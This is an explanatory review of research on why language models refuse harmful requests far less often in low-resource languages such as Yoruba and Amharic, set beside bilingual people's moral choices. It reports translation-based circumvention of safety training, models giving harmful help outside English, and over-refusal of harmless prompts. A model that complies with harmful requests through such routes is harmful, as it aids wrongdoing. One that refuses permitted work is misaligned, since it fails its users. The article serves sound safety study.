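# Weaker recognition of harm in non-dominant languages: language models and bilingual people

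## What does it mean to recognise harm less well in one language?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. These refusals are fairly dependable in English but inconsistent in languages with little text on the web. Psychologists have found a seemingly similar effect in bilingual people, some of whom answer moral problems differently in the language they learned later. In both cases, harm may register less in the weaker language, but that depends on what happens between reading the words and responding to them.

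In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the same 572 harmful requests in 23 languages. It refused 92.7% of them in English and 20.8% in Yoruba, so it refused at least seven in ten of the requests in English but not in Yoruba. For example, when asked for practical help with a crime, the model might decline in English but start to answer in Yoruba.

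In the footbridge dilemma, a small train will kill five people unless the reader pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path. A Spanish speaker who learned English at school may be more willing to push him when she reads the dilemma in English than when she reads it in Spanish. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) found this difference between groups of people, not within the same person. Each participant used only one language, and those who used a foreign language were more willing to push the man.

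### Strong and weak languages

Researchers call a person's native language the L1 and any language learned later an L2. The L2 speakers in these studies can usually follow what they read, but less easily than native speakers. For their first experiment, Costa and colleagues recruited people who had not grown up with the L2 at home. These participants had started learning it at about 14, on average, and rated their ability to read it at 3.1 out of 5.

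Language models are trained on a great deal of text in some languages and very little in others, and English dominates. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on, English accounts for 42.1% of pages but only 18.5% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Most developers do not publish the mix of languages in their training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 stretches of text and counting the languages that appeared. The widely used open models leaned heavily towards English.

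Some languages have very little text for training models. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) calculated that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of documents in FineWeb2, a large cleaned collection of web text in languages other than English. *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper that describes the collection, reports that for 70% of its 1,868 language-script pairs, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model could plausibly learn a fair amount of grammar from such text, even though it contains few examples of how people ask for things, harmful or otherwise.

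Researchers usually call these languages "low-resource", but they draw the line in different places. Aziz and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1% of Common Crawl, so their low-resource languages include Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They class Polish as high-resource, while Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, list it among their mid- and low-resource languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, criticises this loose usage and notes that the number of speakers is a poor guide, since Yoruba has 47 million native speakers. The amount of available text also varies among low-resource languages. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) counted about 258 million tokens (word pieces) of Yoruba across three open collections and 2.9 billion of Swahili, eleven times as many.

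### From a sentence to a refusal

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. It splits text in some languages into much smaller pieces than in others. For one set of translated test prompts, *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) measured how many tokens Qwen2.5-7B needs per word of the English original. The figure was 1.07 for Mandarin and 8.19 for Telugu.

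Each token then becomes a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in this model, which passes through 28 layers. Each layer adds new values to these numbers, based partly on the tokens that came before. The list at a given layer is called the hidden state. Researchers mostly look at the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, because it can carry information from the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model converts that state into a probability for each possible first token of the reply.

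A model refuses when it gives a high probability to openings such as "I'm sorry". Developers usually train models to do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* that most of this work happens in English, on the assumption that the result will carry over to other languages. According to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), Meta tuned Llama 3 for safety in eight languages, which do not include Yoruba.

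### Four places where the chain can break

For a model to refuse a harmful request because it is harmful, four things have to happen in order. The model has to understand the words. Their meaning has to reach the concept of harm that it acquired mostly in English. The harm has to register strongly enough. And that signal has to change what the model writes. ("Recognition" in a model means information that researchers can measure in its hidden states or its behaviour, and implies no feeling.)

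A break at each point is a different explanation of the Yoruba answer:

| Where the chain breaks | Harmless tasks in that language | Harmful and harmless prompts inside the model | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the words: comprehension failure | Poor | Hard to tell apart by any method | Falls, and many replies miss the point |
| Reaching the concept: mapping failure | Good | Differ, if at all, in another way than in English | Falls |
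| Registering the harm: weak signal | Good | Differ in the same way as in English, but harmful prompts score lower | Falls, most of all for the lowest-scoring prompts |
| Acting on it: action failure | Good | Differ as clearly as in English | Falls even for high-scoring prompts |

Models often place sentences with the same meaning close together in a shared concept space in their middle layers, whatever the language. In a mapping failure, a Yoruba request might land outside this space, or land inside it without reaching the part that safety training tied to refusal. Oppong and colleagues argue that this kind of failure occurs in four African languages.

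The last column falls in every row, so an answered request does little to show which row applies. Aziz and colleagues point out that a model that fails to recognise harm looks the same from outside as one that recognises it but does not act. They use "action failure" more broadly than the table does, for any case where information about harm is present but the model does not refuse. Part of their evidence, a drop in harm scores in low-resource languages, belongs in the weak-signal row.

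Refusal rates can also mislead. Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, but it also refused 39.8% of the harmless ones. The difference between the two rates, its refusal selectivity, was only 3.7 points, so the harmfulness of a request had little effect on whether the model refused it. A muddled reply to a request the model didn't understand also gets the same "non-harmful" label as a principled refusal. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) asked models to state in English the aim of each harmful request. Four small models managed this for 99.2% of English requests, but for only 10.0–48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages.

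This makes the column on harmless tasks important, but it is easy to base on the wrong test. An exam that is too hard is a poor measure of whether a model can follow a plain request. Aziz and colleagues report scores on Global-MMLU, a translated set of four-option exam questions on which guessing earns 25%. Their three models scored between 23.0% and 27.9% in Yoruba, but that doesn't necessarily mean they couldn't understand it. One of them, Google's Gemma 2 9B, scored only 28.9% in Swahili, yet it refused 86.2% of harmful requests in that language and 1.0% of harmless ones, so it evidently understood Swahili well enough to tell them apart. Asking a model to restate the request, as Nawal and colleagues did, is a fairer test.

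Several steps can also fail together, since a failure at one step affects the later ones. A model that only half-understands a request will probably produce a weak harm signal as well. A low score is therefore evidence for the weak-signal explanation only once someone has checked comprehension.

The same chain applies to people, but it is measured differently. Comprehension questions test whether readers understood the dilemma, sweat on the skin gives a rough measure of how strongly they react, and the choice comes last. Costa and colleagues attribute the L2 effect to weaker emotion, which is the third link. In both models and people, this link can be called "harm salience", meaning how strongly harm registers once the content is understood. A model that answers has failed, because its developers decided it should refuse, but Costa and colleagues told participants in their larger experiment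 that no choice was incorrect. A woman who would push the man in English may have recognised the harm and given more weight to saving the five.

### Measuring harm in a hidden state

To fill in the table's third column, researchers need a number for how harmful a prompt looks from inside the model. The standard method takes a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the hidden state of each at a chosen layer, and averages each set. The line from the harmless average to the harmful one, scaled to length 1, is the harm direction:

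v = (mean of harmful states − mean of harmless states) / (length of that difference)

A prompt's harm score is the dot product of its hidden state h with v, calculated by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results. A higher score means the state lies further towards the harmful end.

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands. In English, the harmful prompts average (4, 5) and the harmless ones average (1, 1). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the average harmless one scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Suppose also that the model refuses when the score exceeds 4.

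If the signal is weak, a translated harmful prompt might be at (2, 3) and score 3.6, while a harmless one at (0, 0.5) scores 0.4. The harmful prompt still scores higher, but the model answers it because 3.6 is below the threshold of 4. In another language, the harmful prompt might be at (−2, 4) and the harmless one at (2, 1). These points are as far apart as the two English averages, but both score 2.0 because the difference between them is at right angles to v. The model represents the two prompts differently, but the English direction doesn't capture the difference, as mapping failure predicts. If the harmful prompt scored 6.4 and the model answered anyway, it would be failing to act on harm it had recognised.

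A probe, a more flexible version of the same idea, is a simple classifier that learns from labelled hidden states which weighting of their numbers best separates the two kinds of prompt. Balani and Panda fitted theirs on English states alone, then applied it to nine other languages to test whether the English distinction also holds there. Fitting a probe in the target language instead tests whether the model's hidden states in that language contain any distinction a probe can use. Neither test shows that the model itself uses the distinction the probe finds.

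Researchers usually evaluate a probe or a harm score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If harmful prompts score 6, 5 and 3 and harmless prompts score 4, 2 and 1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the signal is weak. Subtracting 3 from every score in the example would leave the AUROC at 0.89, but a model that refuses only above a fixed threshold, say 4, would stop refusing.

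The score can also be high for reasons unrelated to harm. Balani and Panda found that a classifier given only the length of each prompt scored 0.688 on a common pairing of harmful and harmless prompts, because the two sets came from different sources. Against hard negatives, which are harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, a length-only classifier scored 0.534.

Aziz and colleagues use the name "harmfulness direction" for the same construction that Wang and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues call a "refusal direction". The second name comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on such a direction. Both can be called a "harm direction", but it matters where in the prompt the states come from. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues,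 2025) compared two positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, the states for harmful requests that the model went on to accept were still close to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, they were close to those for other accepted requests. Arditi and colleagues took their states from those later tokens, so a score of their kind may partly reflect the decision to refuse that it would be used to explain.

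Representing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differed. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. When a model reads a language badly, some of what a judge counts as refusal could well be due to inability or an unclear request.

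## How much less often do models refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages?

Small open models refuse harmful requests about half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The drop varies by model, and some barely change while others almost stop refusing. A few of the rates also depend heavily on which program scores the responses. There is much less evidence on the strongest models of 2026.

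The gap drew attention in 2023, when Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, complied with them far more often. Deng and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Wenxuan Wang and colleagues published three further papers in 2024. Aziz and colleagues summarise the common finding that unsafe answers are more frequent in languages with fewer resources. The papers by Shen and Wang and their colleagues also found more irrelevant answers outside English, even from models with some multilingual safety training.

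*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reprints the 2024 scores from Wenxuan Wang's group, which rate how harmless each model's replies were in ten languages. ChatGPT scored 99.0 in English and 62.6 in Bengali. Vicuna, an early open chat model, fell from 94.0 to 18.4, but its average of 69.3 over the ten languages obscures that drop. ChatGPT had the best average of the four models compared, but its lowest score was lower than that of Google's PaLM 2, which never scored below 70.1. Yong and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the score for the worst language as well as the average.

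### Three open models in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues give a fuller breakdown. They used PolyRefuse, which Wang and colleagues made by translating English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate, and added nine more languages in the same way. The harmful prompts come from three older English test sets, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Aziz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language, and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to identify refusals.

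On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones such as Arabic and Hindi, and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. Most of the drop is therefore between the medium- and low-resource languages. Refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to 9.8% in low-resource ones, or 6.5% without Yoruba. Even in the low-resource languages, the models tried to answer most requests, whether harmful or harmless.

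The averages hide a lot. This table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless ones:

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 / 0.4 | 97.9 / 2.0 | 92.7 / 0.4 |
| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |
| Burmese | 29.5 / 8.4 | 54.9 / 3.8 | 40.2 / 8.0 |
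| Khmer | 31.1 / 7.0 | 74.3 / 5.4 | 44.8 / 5.2 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 / 11.6 | 67.0 / 5.8 | 40.9 / 4.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |

The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of language. In English, refusal selectivity (the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones) was at least 89 points for every model. Across the six low-resource languages, it averaged 60.1 points for Gemma, 26.6 for Llama and 15.3 for Qwen. Gemma's refusal rate for harmful requests was only about 12 points lower in Swahili than in English. Qwen was even less selective in Amharic than in Yoruba, refusing a slightly larger share of harmless requests than of harmful ones.

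Qwen and Llama refused the fewest harmful requests in Amharic, while Gemma refused the fewest in Burmese. Among the low-resource languages, Qwen refused the most harmful requests in Yoruba, but subtracting its refusal rate for harmless requests makes Yoruba its second-worst. Among better-resourced languages, the amount of web text doesn't determine the order of refusal rates. Llama refused 76.6% of harmful requests in Hebrew, but 57.0% in Japanese and 50.5% in Korean, which both have more web text.

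### How much depends on the judge

Wang and colleagues had already tested the same three models on PolyRefuse in 14 languages. They used a different scoring method, translating the replies back into English and using a classifier called WildGuard to label each one as refusing or complying. In English, the models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of harmful requests. In Yoruba, Gemma complied with 56.6%, Qwen with 74.0% and Llama with 82.9%. In every other language, all three models complied with less than 30%.

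Both teams found a large drop in Yoruba, but their numbers are inconsistent. A reply can't both refuse and comply, so a model's refusal and compliance rates on the same prompts should add up to no more than 100%. For Gemma in Yoruba, Aziz and colleagues' 66.6% refusal rate and Wang and colleagues' 56.6% compliance rate add up to 123.2%. For Qwen, the total is 117.5%. In English, the totals for the three models are between 94.6% and 99.1%. Some of the mismatch could come from differences in how the teams generated the replies, but much of it probably comes from the judges, because replies in Yoruba are harder to judge. Gemma's true refusal rate in Yoruba could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 67%.

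Aziz and colleagues also rescored the replies they had collected with two multilingual moderation classifiers, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. Llama's refusal rate in Japanese was 57.0% when scored by GPT-4o-mini, 65.0% by Qwen3Guard and 95.3% by PolyGuard. In Korean, the rates were 50.5%, 57.5% and 95.6%, in the same order. Llama's refusal rate in English was 97.2% when scored by PolyGuard, so the gap between English and these two languages almost disappears with that classifier.

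Politeness may be part of the reason. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe a joint test by public AI institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere, in which native speakers checked the replies. They noticed that models avoided direct rejections in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, where a blunt no would seem impolite. A judge that looks for clear refusals could easily miss these indirect ones.

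The low-resource gap changes less when a different model labels the refusals. PolyGuard covers none of the six low-resource languages, but Qwen3Guard covers four. In those four, switching from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3Guard changed each model's average refusal rate for harmful requests by less than 4 points. Qwen3Guard also labeled many more responses to harmless requests as refusals, especially Qwen's. In Burmese, Qwen's selectivity falls from 21.1 points under GPT-4o-mini to 5.0 under Qwen3Guard. If Qwen3Guard's labels are correct, Qwen was close to indiscriminate in Burmese as well as in Amharic and Yoruba.

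Aziz and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels by having people label 600 of the low-resource replies, 100 in each language. The labels matched on 92.5% of the replies, ranging from 88% in Burmese to 97% in Swahili. Where they differed, it was usually because GPT-4o-mini had labeled a reply a refusal and the people had not. GPT-4o-mini labeled 146 replies as refusals, while the people labeled 127. The low-resource refusal rates are therefore probably a little too high, which would make the real gap slightly wider. The human labels aren't a perfect standard, though, because the annotators worked with a machine translation beside each reply.

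Disagreement was higher for some languages in the institutes' test. Vij and colleagues' automatic judge differed from human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the reply opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

Aziz and colleagues stopped every reply at 128 tokens, which could add to this problem. At the rates Balani and Panda measured for Qwen's tokenizer, 128 tokens hold the equivalent of about 120 English words in Mandarin but only 16 in Telugu. Telugu wasn't among the 23 languages, but in any language that a model splits so finely, the judge may receive only the opening warning and not the answer that would have followed.

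### Useless answers and translated prompts

Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language replies as non-refusals unless they clearly declined. The 56.1% non-refusal rate for harmful requests in low-resource languages is therefore an upper limit on how often the models gave harmful help. The real figure could be much lower for a model that writes the language badly.

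Vij and colleagues found the same problem. Gibberish and invented content were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in the better-resourced languages. One Telugu reply to a question about a private individual's family became an incoherent account of a film career, then switched to English to discuss an unrelated actress. Such a reply is neither a refusal nor a leak of private information. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the project because replies like this fit neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable".

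Machine translation is another possible source of error. If Google Translate garbles a harmful request, a model might answer it because the translation is no longer harmful. To check for this, Aziz and colleagues translated the prompts back into English and scored their similarity to the originals out of 100. Harmful prompts scored between 93.2 and 96.4 in the high-resource languages, and between 88.1 (Khmer) and 94.5 (Sinhala) in the low-resource ones. The low-resource translations are therefore somewhat worse, but they keep most of the meaning. Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that this check can't show whether a prompt sounds natural or whether a native speaker would find it equally harmful.

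Still, bad translation can't explain most of the gap in Swahili. All three models received the same Swahili prompts, and Gemma refused most of them while Qwen refused fewer than a quarter. The translated prompts must have kept enough of their harmful meaning for Gemma to refuse them.

Even when English test prompts are translated well, they can miss harmful requests that people in a particular place would make. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, about 900 in each language, and to mark whether the harm was global or local. The speakers marked 34% of the prompts as local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. One Filipino prompt was about denying schooling to the Badjao, an indigenous group that the Philippine education system has neglected.

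A prompt can also stop being harmful when it is translated for people in another country. The institutes' Cantonese annotators judged replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test copyright violation with a T. S. Eliot poem, but Eliot's work has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, recommends testing language and culture both separately and together. According to the Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a model may behave safely in a language test but fail when the same exchange relies on local idioms or social norms.

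Aziz and colleagues tested their three models on local harms using IndoSafety, a benchmark in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. It includes risks specific to Indonesia, such as religious and ethnic tensions, and native speakers wrote or edited the prompts. Qwen refused 6.0% of the prompts, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. These rates are very low, but there is no English comparison. The benchmark also covers misinformation and over-reliance on chatbots, and models may well answer many such prompts in English too.

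Prompts written by native speakers are more realistic, but their severity varies between languages, so a difference in refusal rates may come from the prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues therefore made a second test set by translating their English prompts, so that every language faced the same requests. PolyRefuse also uses the same requests in every language, which makes it suitable for testing whether a model treats one request differently in two languages. It's a poor guide to how safe a model is for people in Lagos or Phnom Penh, because its prompts are less realistic than those written by native speakers.

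### Larger and newer models

Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024, and the versions above are small. The institutes tested two somewhat larger open models, Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, in ten languages. People judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. For both models, the share of acceptable replies in every language was within about 10–15% of the English result.

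That gap is far smaller than the one Aziz and colleagues found, probably in large part because the languages were different. Swahili is the only one of their six low-resource languages in the institutes' test, and the smaller Gemma 2 did better in it than in the other five. Even in Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 points depending on the type of harm. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored below the best language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

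There is less evidence for commercial models. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in four West African languages in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of the English prompts, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers. It is believable that the model refuses less often in these languages, but the test is too weak to measure the size of the gap. It used 14 prompts per language, so chance alone could move a rate by about 25 points either way. The English prompts were blunt, while the others placed a similar intent in a cultural or historical setting, so the effect of language can't be separated from that of framing. The scoring looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so a longer refusal written entirely in Yoruba would count as compliance.

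Developers' reports have not filled the gap. In 2025, Yong and colleagues looked at the top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. Of the 24 that came with a technical report, 20 supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and attempts to break it. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handles difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model could improve overall without improving in every language.

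Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives more detail, though not about low-resource languages. It covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, which are all high- or medium-resource languages by the Common Crawl thresholds that Aziz and colleagues use. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the requests without the standing instructions it receives on Anthropic's chat site, and to 99.53% with them. It refused almost no harmless requests in either setting.

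Anthropic pooled the seven languages, which don't include Yoruba or Amharic, into each of these figures. If each language had the same number of prompts, an average of 99.53% means that every language scored at least 96.7%, which is reassuring for people who use the chat site in Hindi or Arabic. The 94.67% average is much less reassuring, because one language could have scored as low as 62.7% if the other six scored 100%.

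Anthropic did test Fable 5.1's knowledge in low-resource languages. The model averaged 94.0% across 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, on Global-MMLU, the translated exam on which the small open models scored close to guessing in Yoruba. This is another average, but a model with that score can probably follow a plain request in most of those languages. If it still refused fewer harmful requests in Yoruba than in English, poor comprehension would be a much less likely explanation than it is for Qwen2.5-7B.

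## Do models fail because they do not understand the request?

The simplest explanation of the refusal gap is that a model can't recognize harm in a request it doesn't understand. This explanation doesn't require any fault in the model's safety training. A model can write a fluent reply based on a few familiar words, but it has to understand the request to refuse it for the right reason.

Larger models understand most of the harmful requests they receive in non-dominant languages but still give more harmful answers than they do in English, so poor comprehension is probably not the whole explanation. If it were, models would also do badly on harmless tasks, the gap with English would shrink as they learned to read the language better, and they would refuse the harmful requests they understood as often as they do in English. Much of the evidence on small models fits these predictions.

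### Replies that miss the point

Newer tests have also found more irrelevant answers outside English, as the 2024 papers did. On the harmless prompts in *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, models gave more off-target replies in African languages than in English. Those prompts contained nothing to refuse, so weak language ability is the likely cause. However, the amount of text available in a language is only a rough guide to how often models reply off-target. Such replies were much more common in Igbo than in Chichewa, although the benchmark puts both in its lowest resource tier.

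*RedVox* (2026), a test of models that take spoken requests, calls a reply "safe by accident" when the model misunderstood a harmful request and answered something harmless instead.

Nawal and colleagues measured how often replies are harmless only because the model failed to produce a usable answer. They gave models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool for opening the page. They translated the requests into six languages but kept the pages, which contained harmful help, in English. An automatic judge then classified the replies that gave no harmful help. For four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 70.1% of those replies in English were refusals and 23.8% were failures. In Igbo, 27.3% were refusals and 71.1% were failures.

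The small models also opened the page for 92.1% of harmful requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, compared with 61.7% in English. This is what one would expect if the models understood the requests poorly, because a model that recognised only the web address might well open the page.

### Words cut into small pieces

One possible cause of poor comprehension is the way models split words into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary by giving common letter sequences their own tokens, and most of the text they use is in a few large languages, so words in other languages break into more tokens. The average number of tokens per word is called tokenizer fertility.

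For example, the English word "poison" might be a single token, and the model has learned that token's starting list of numbers from thousands of uses. The equivalent word in another language might split into five fragments that also appear in unrelated words and don't individually mean "poison". The model's early layers then have to assemble the meaning from the fragments, with few examples to learn from. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) proposes that this leaves safety concepts only loosely tied to the fragments, so the model has trouble applying its refusal training.

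Splitting words into many tokens could plausibly make a request harder for a model to understand, but this effect is hard to separate from that of a shortage of training text. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared fertility, the average number of tokens per word, with exam accuracy for ten models in five subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 comparisons, but the relationship was statistically significant in only 24. Languages with little training text also tend to have high fertility, so either could explain the lower accuracy. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured tokens per character instead, because Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese don't put spaces between words. A language's share of web text still predicted differences inside the models after controlling for tokens per character.

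*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a fault in the step that divides text before tokenization. The fault breaks up words in scripts that attach vowel signs to consonants, such as those of Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala. The result looks like a data shortage, so developers may pay for more text, which can't fix it. The fault doesn't affect Latin letters, so it can't explain failures in Swahili or Yoruba.

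### How much comprehension is enough?

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, compared how well models recognise harm in a language with how well they know that language in general. They trained a small classifier on hidden states from a middle layer, using prompts in English, Chinese and Korean. They then tested whether it could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in Swahili. For Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, they plotted the classifier's accuracy against the model's score on a Swahili translation of MMLU, the English exam on which Global-MMLU is based. The points fitted this curve:

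safety accuracy = c × (1 − a × e^(−b × MMLU accuracy))

Here c is the ceiling, a sets how far below it the curve starts, and b sets how fast the curve rises. Each extra exam point closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 95%, a model with an exam score of 25% recognises harm with 55% accuracy, and every ten extra exam points halve the gap. Accuracy would then be 75% at an exam score of 35%, 85% at 45% and 90% at 55%.

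A curve that levels off like this implies that comprehension matters much more for models that barely read the language than for those that read it fairly well. If a model on the flat part of the curve still answers harmful requests, better comprehension is unlikely to help much.

The fit has an R² of 0.988, meaning the curve accounts for 98.8% of the variation in the classifier's accuracy. But Yang and colleagues list six sizes of Qwen2.5, so the curve probably rests on about six points, and a formula with three adjustable constants can fit six points closely. Their fits for Thai and for the newer Qwen3 models were looser, with R² averaging about 0.90. Larger models are also better at most things, so the curve can't show that comprehension causes better recognition of harm. The curve also describes what a classifier can detect inside a model, which may differ from what the model refuses.

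### Exam scores close to guessing

The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested scored between 23.0% and 34.5% on Global-MMLU in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. Random guessing would score 25%. Yet Gemma 2 9B distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones well in Swahili, even though its Global-MMLU score in that language was little better than guessing.

The exam scores are weak evidence about comprehension. Aziz and colleagues used the exam only to check that their change to the models did no damage. For that, they needed to compare scores before and after the change, but the scores themselves didn't have to be accurate. They don't say how they prompted the models or scored the answers, and they give no English scores for comparison.

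These details can affect scores a lot. *Global MMLU* (2024), the paper that introduced the exam, tested the same three models after showing them five solved examples, with instructions in the language of the question. Without examples, a model could score lower even if it knew just as much. Yang and colleagues, using their own translations, report average scores across Swahili, Bengali and Javanese of 43.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 44.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Aziz and colleagues give Qwen 26.9% in Swahili. Both Qwen figures could be right only if it averaged about 51.5% in Bengali and Javanese.

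Professionals translated the Swahili and Yoruba versions, so poor translation is an unlikely explanation in those languages. The Amharic and Sinhala versions began as machine translations, which volunteers partly corrected.

In all four languages, Llama scored higher than Gemma on the exam, but Gemma was much better at refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The exam therefore did not measure the ability that refusal depends on.

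Even a carefully run exam tests knowledge as well as comprehension, so a low score may understate how well a model understands a language. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), the newer Qwen3-8B scored about 68% in English and 20% in Swahili on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question. *AfriqueLLM* tested it on a simpler task, sorting requests by what the user wanted, and it scored 85.3% in English and 70.1% in Swahili, but only 50.4% in Amharic and 23.9% in Yoruba. On the same task, Google's Gemma 3 4B did better in Swahili (84.4%) than in English (79.4%).

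The older Gemma 2 9B therefore probably reads Swahili much better than its exam score suggests. In Yoruba, Qwen3-8B did badly on the simple task too, which is much stronger evidence of poor comprehension than a low exam score.

### Topic, intent and local meaning

A model can understand part of a request and miss the rest. Someone who asks how to keep rat poison away from children and someone who wants to poison a neighbour are both asking about poison. A model that recognises only that word can identify the topic but can't tell the two intentions apart.

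PolyRefuse's harmless prompts are everyday instructions that mostly concern different topics from the harmful ones, so a model could tell them apart by topic without judging intent. Gemma's good result in Swahili shows that it recognises dangerous topics, but it may be worse at judging intent. Balani and Panda found that when harmless prompts are worded like harmful ones, models' internal separation of the two weakens in lower-resource languages.

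Models can misjudge intent in English too. In *TukaBench*, they often refused about half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. They may have been reacting to alarming words rather than the meaning of the whole sentence.

Models can also miss a harmful request when it contains no alarming words. When Aziz and colleagues tested their harm classifiers on Indonesian and related languages, most of the remaining errors concerned privacy leaks, misleading information and over-reliance on chatbots, where the wording is less direct than in a request about weapons. Yang and colleagues found that a model given their safety training still answered unsafely to 11% of prompts that only implied a harmful aim, compared with 3% when the aim was easier to recognise.

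A model that reads some expressions literally will miss their meaning. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent who seem to have adopted Western values. They also mention a crude Chinese word that can be used to praise exceptional talent. A model that knows only the literal meaning might object to the compliment. Models can make these comprehension mistakes even in languages with plenty of training text, but the mistakes can't explain why models refuse translated requests for help with ordinary crimes less often.

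### Harmful answers that show understanding

A model that gives useful help with a harmful request has usually understood the request. The quality of the answers is therefore the best test of whether models fail because they do not understand.

Small models do give less effective harmful answers outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) scored replies to adversarial prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. Among replies that did not refuse, the average harmfulness score in English was 73 out of 100 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In other languages, it was 51 for Llama and 55 for Qwen. Part of the drop probably came from cutting every reply off at 768 tokens, which hold less text in languages whose words are split into more tokens.

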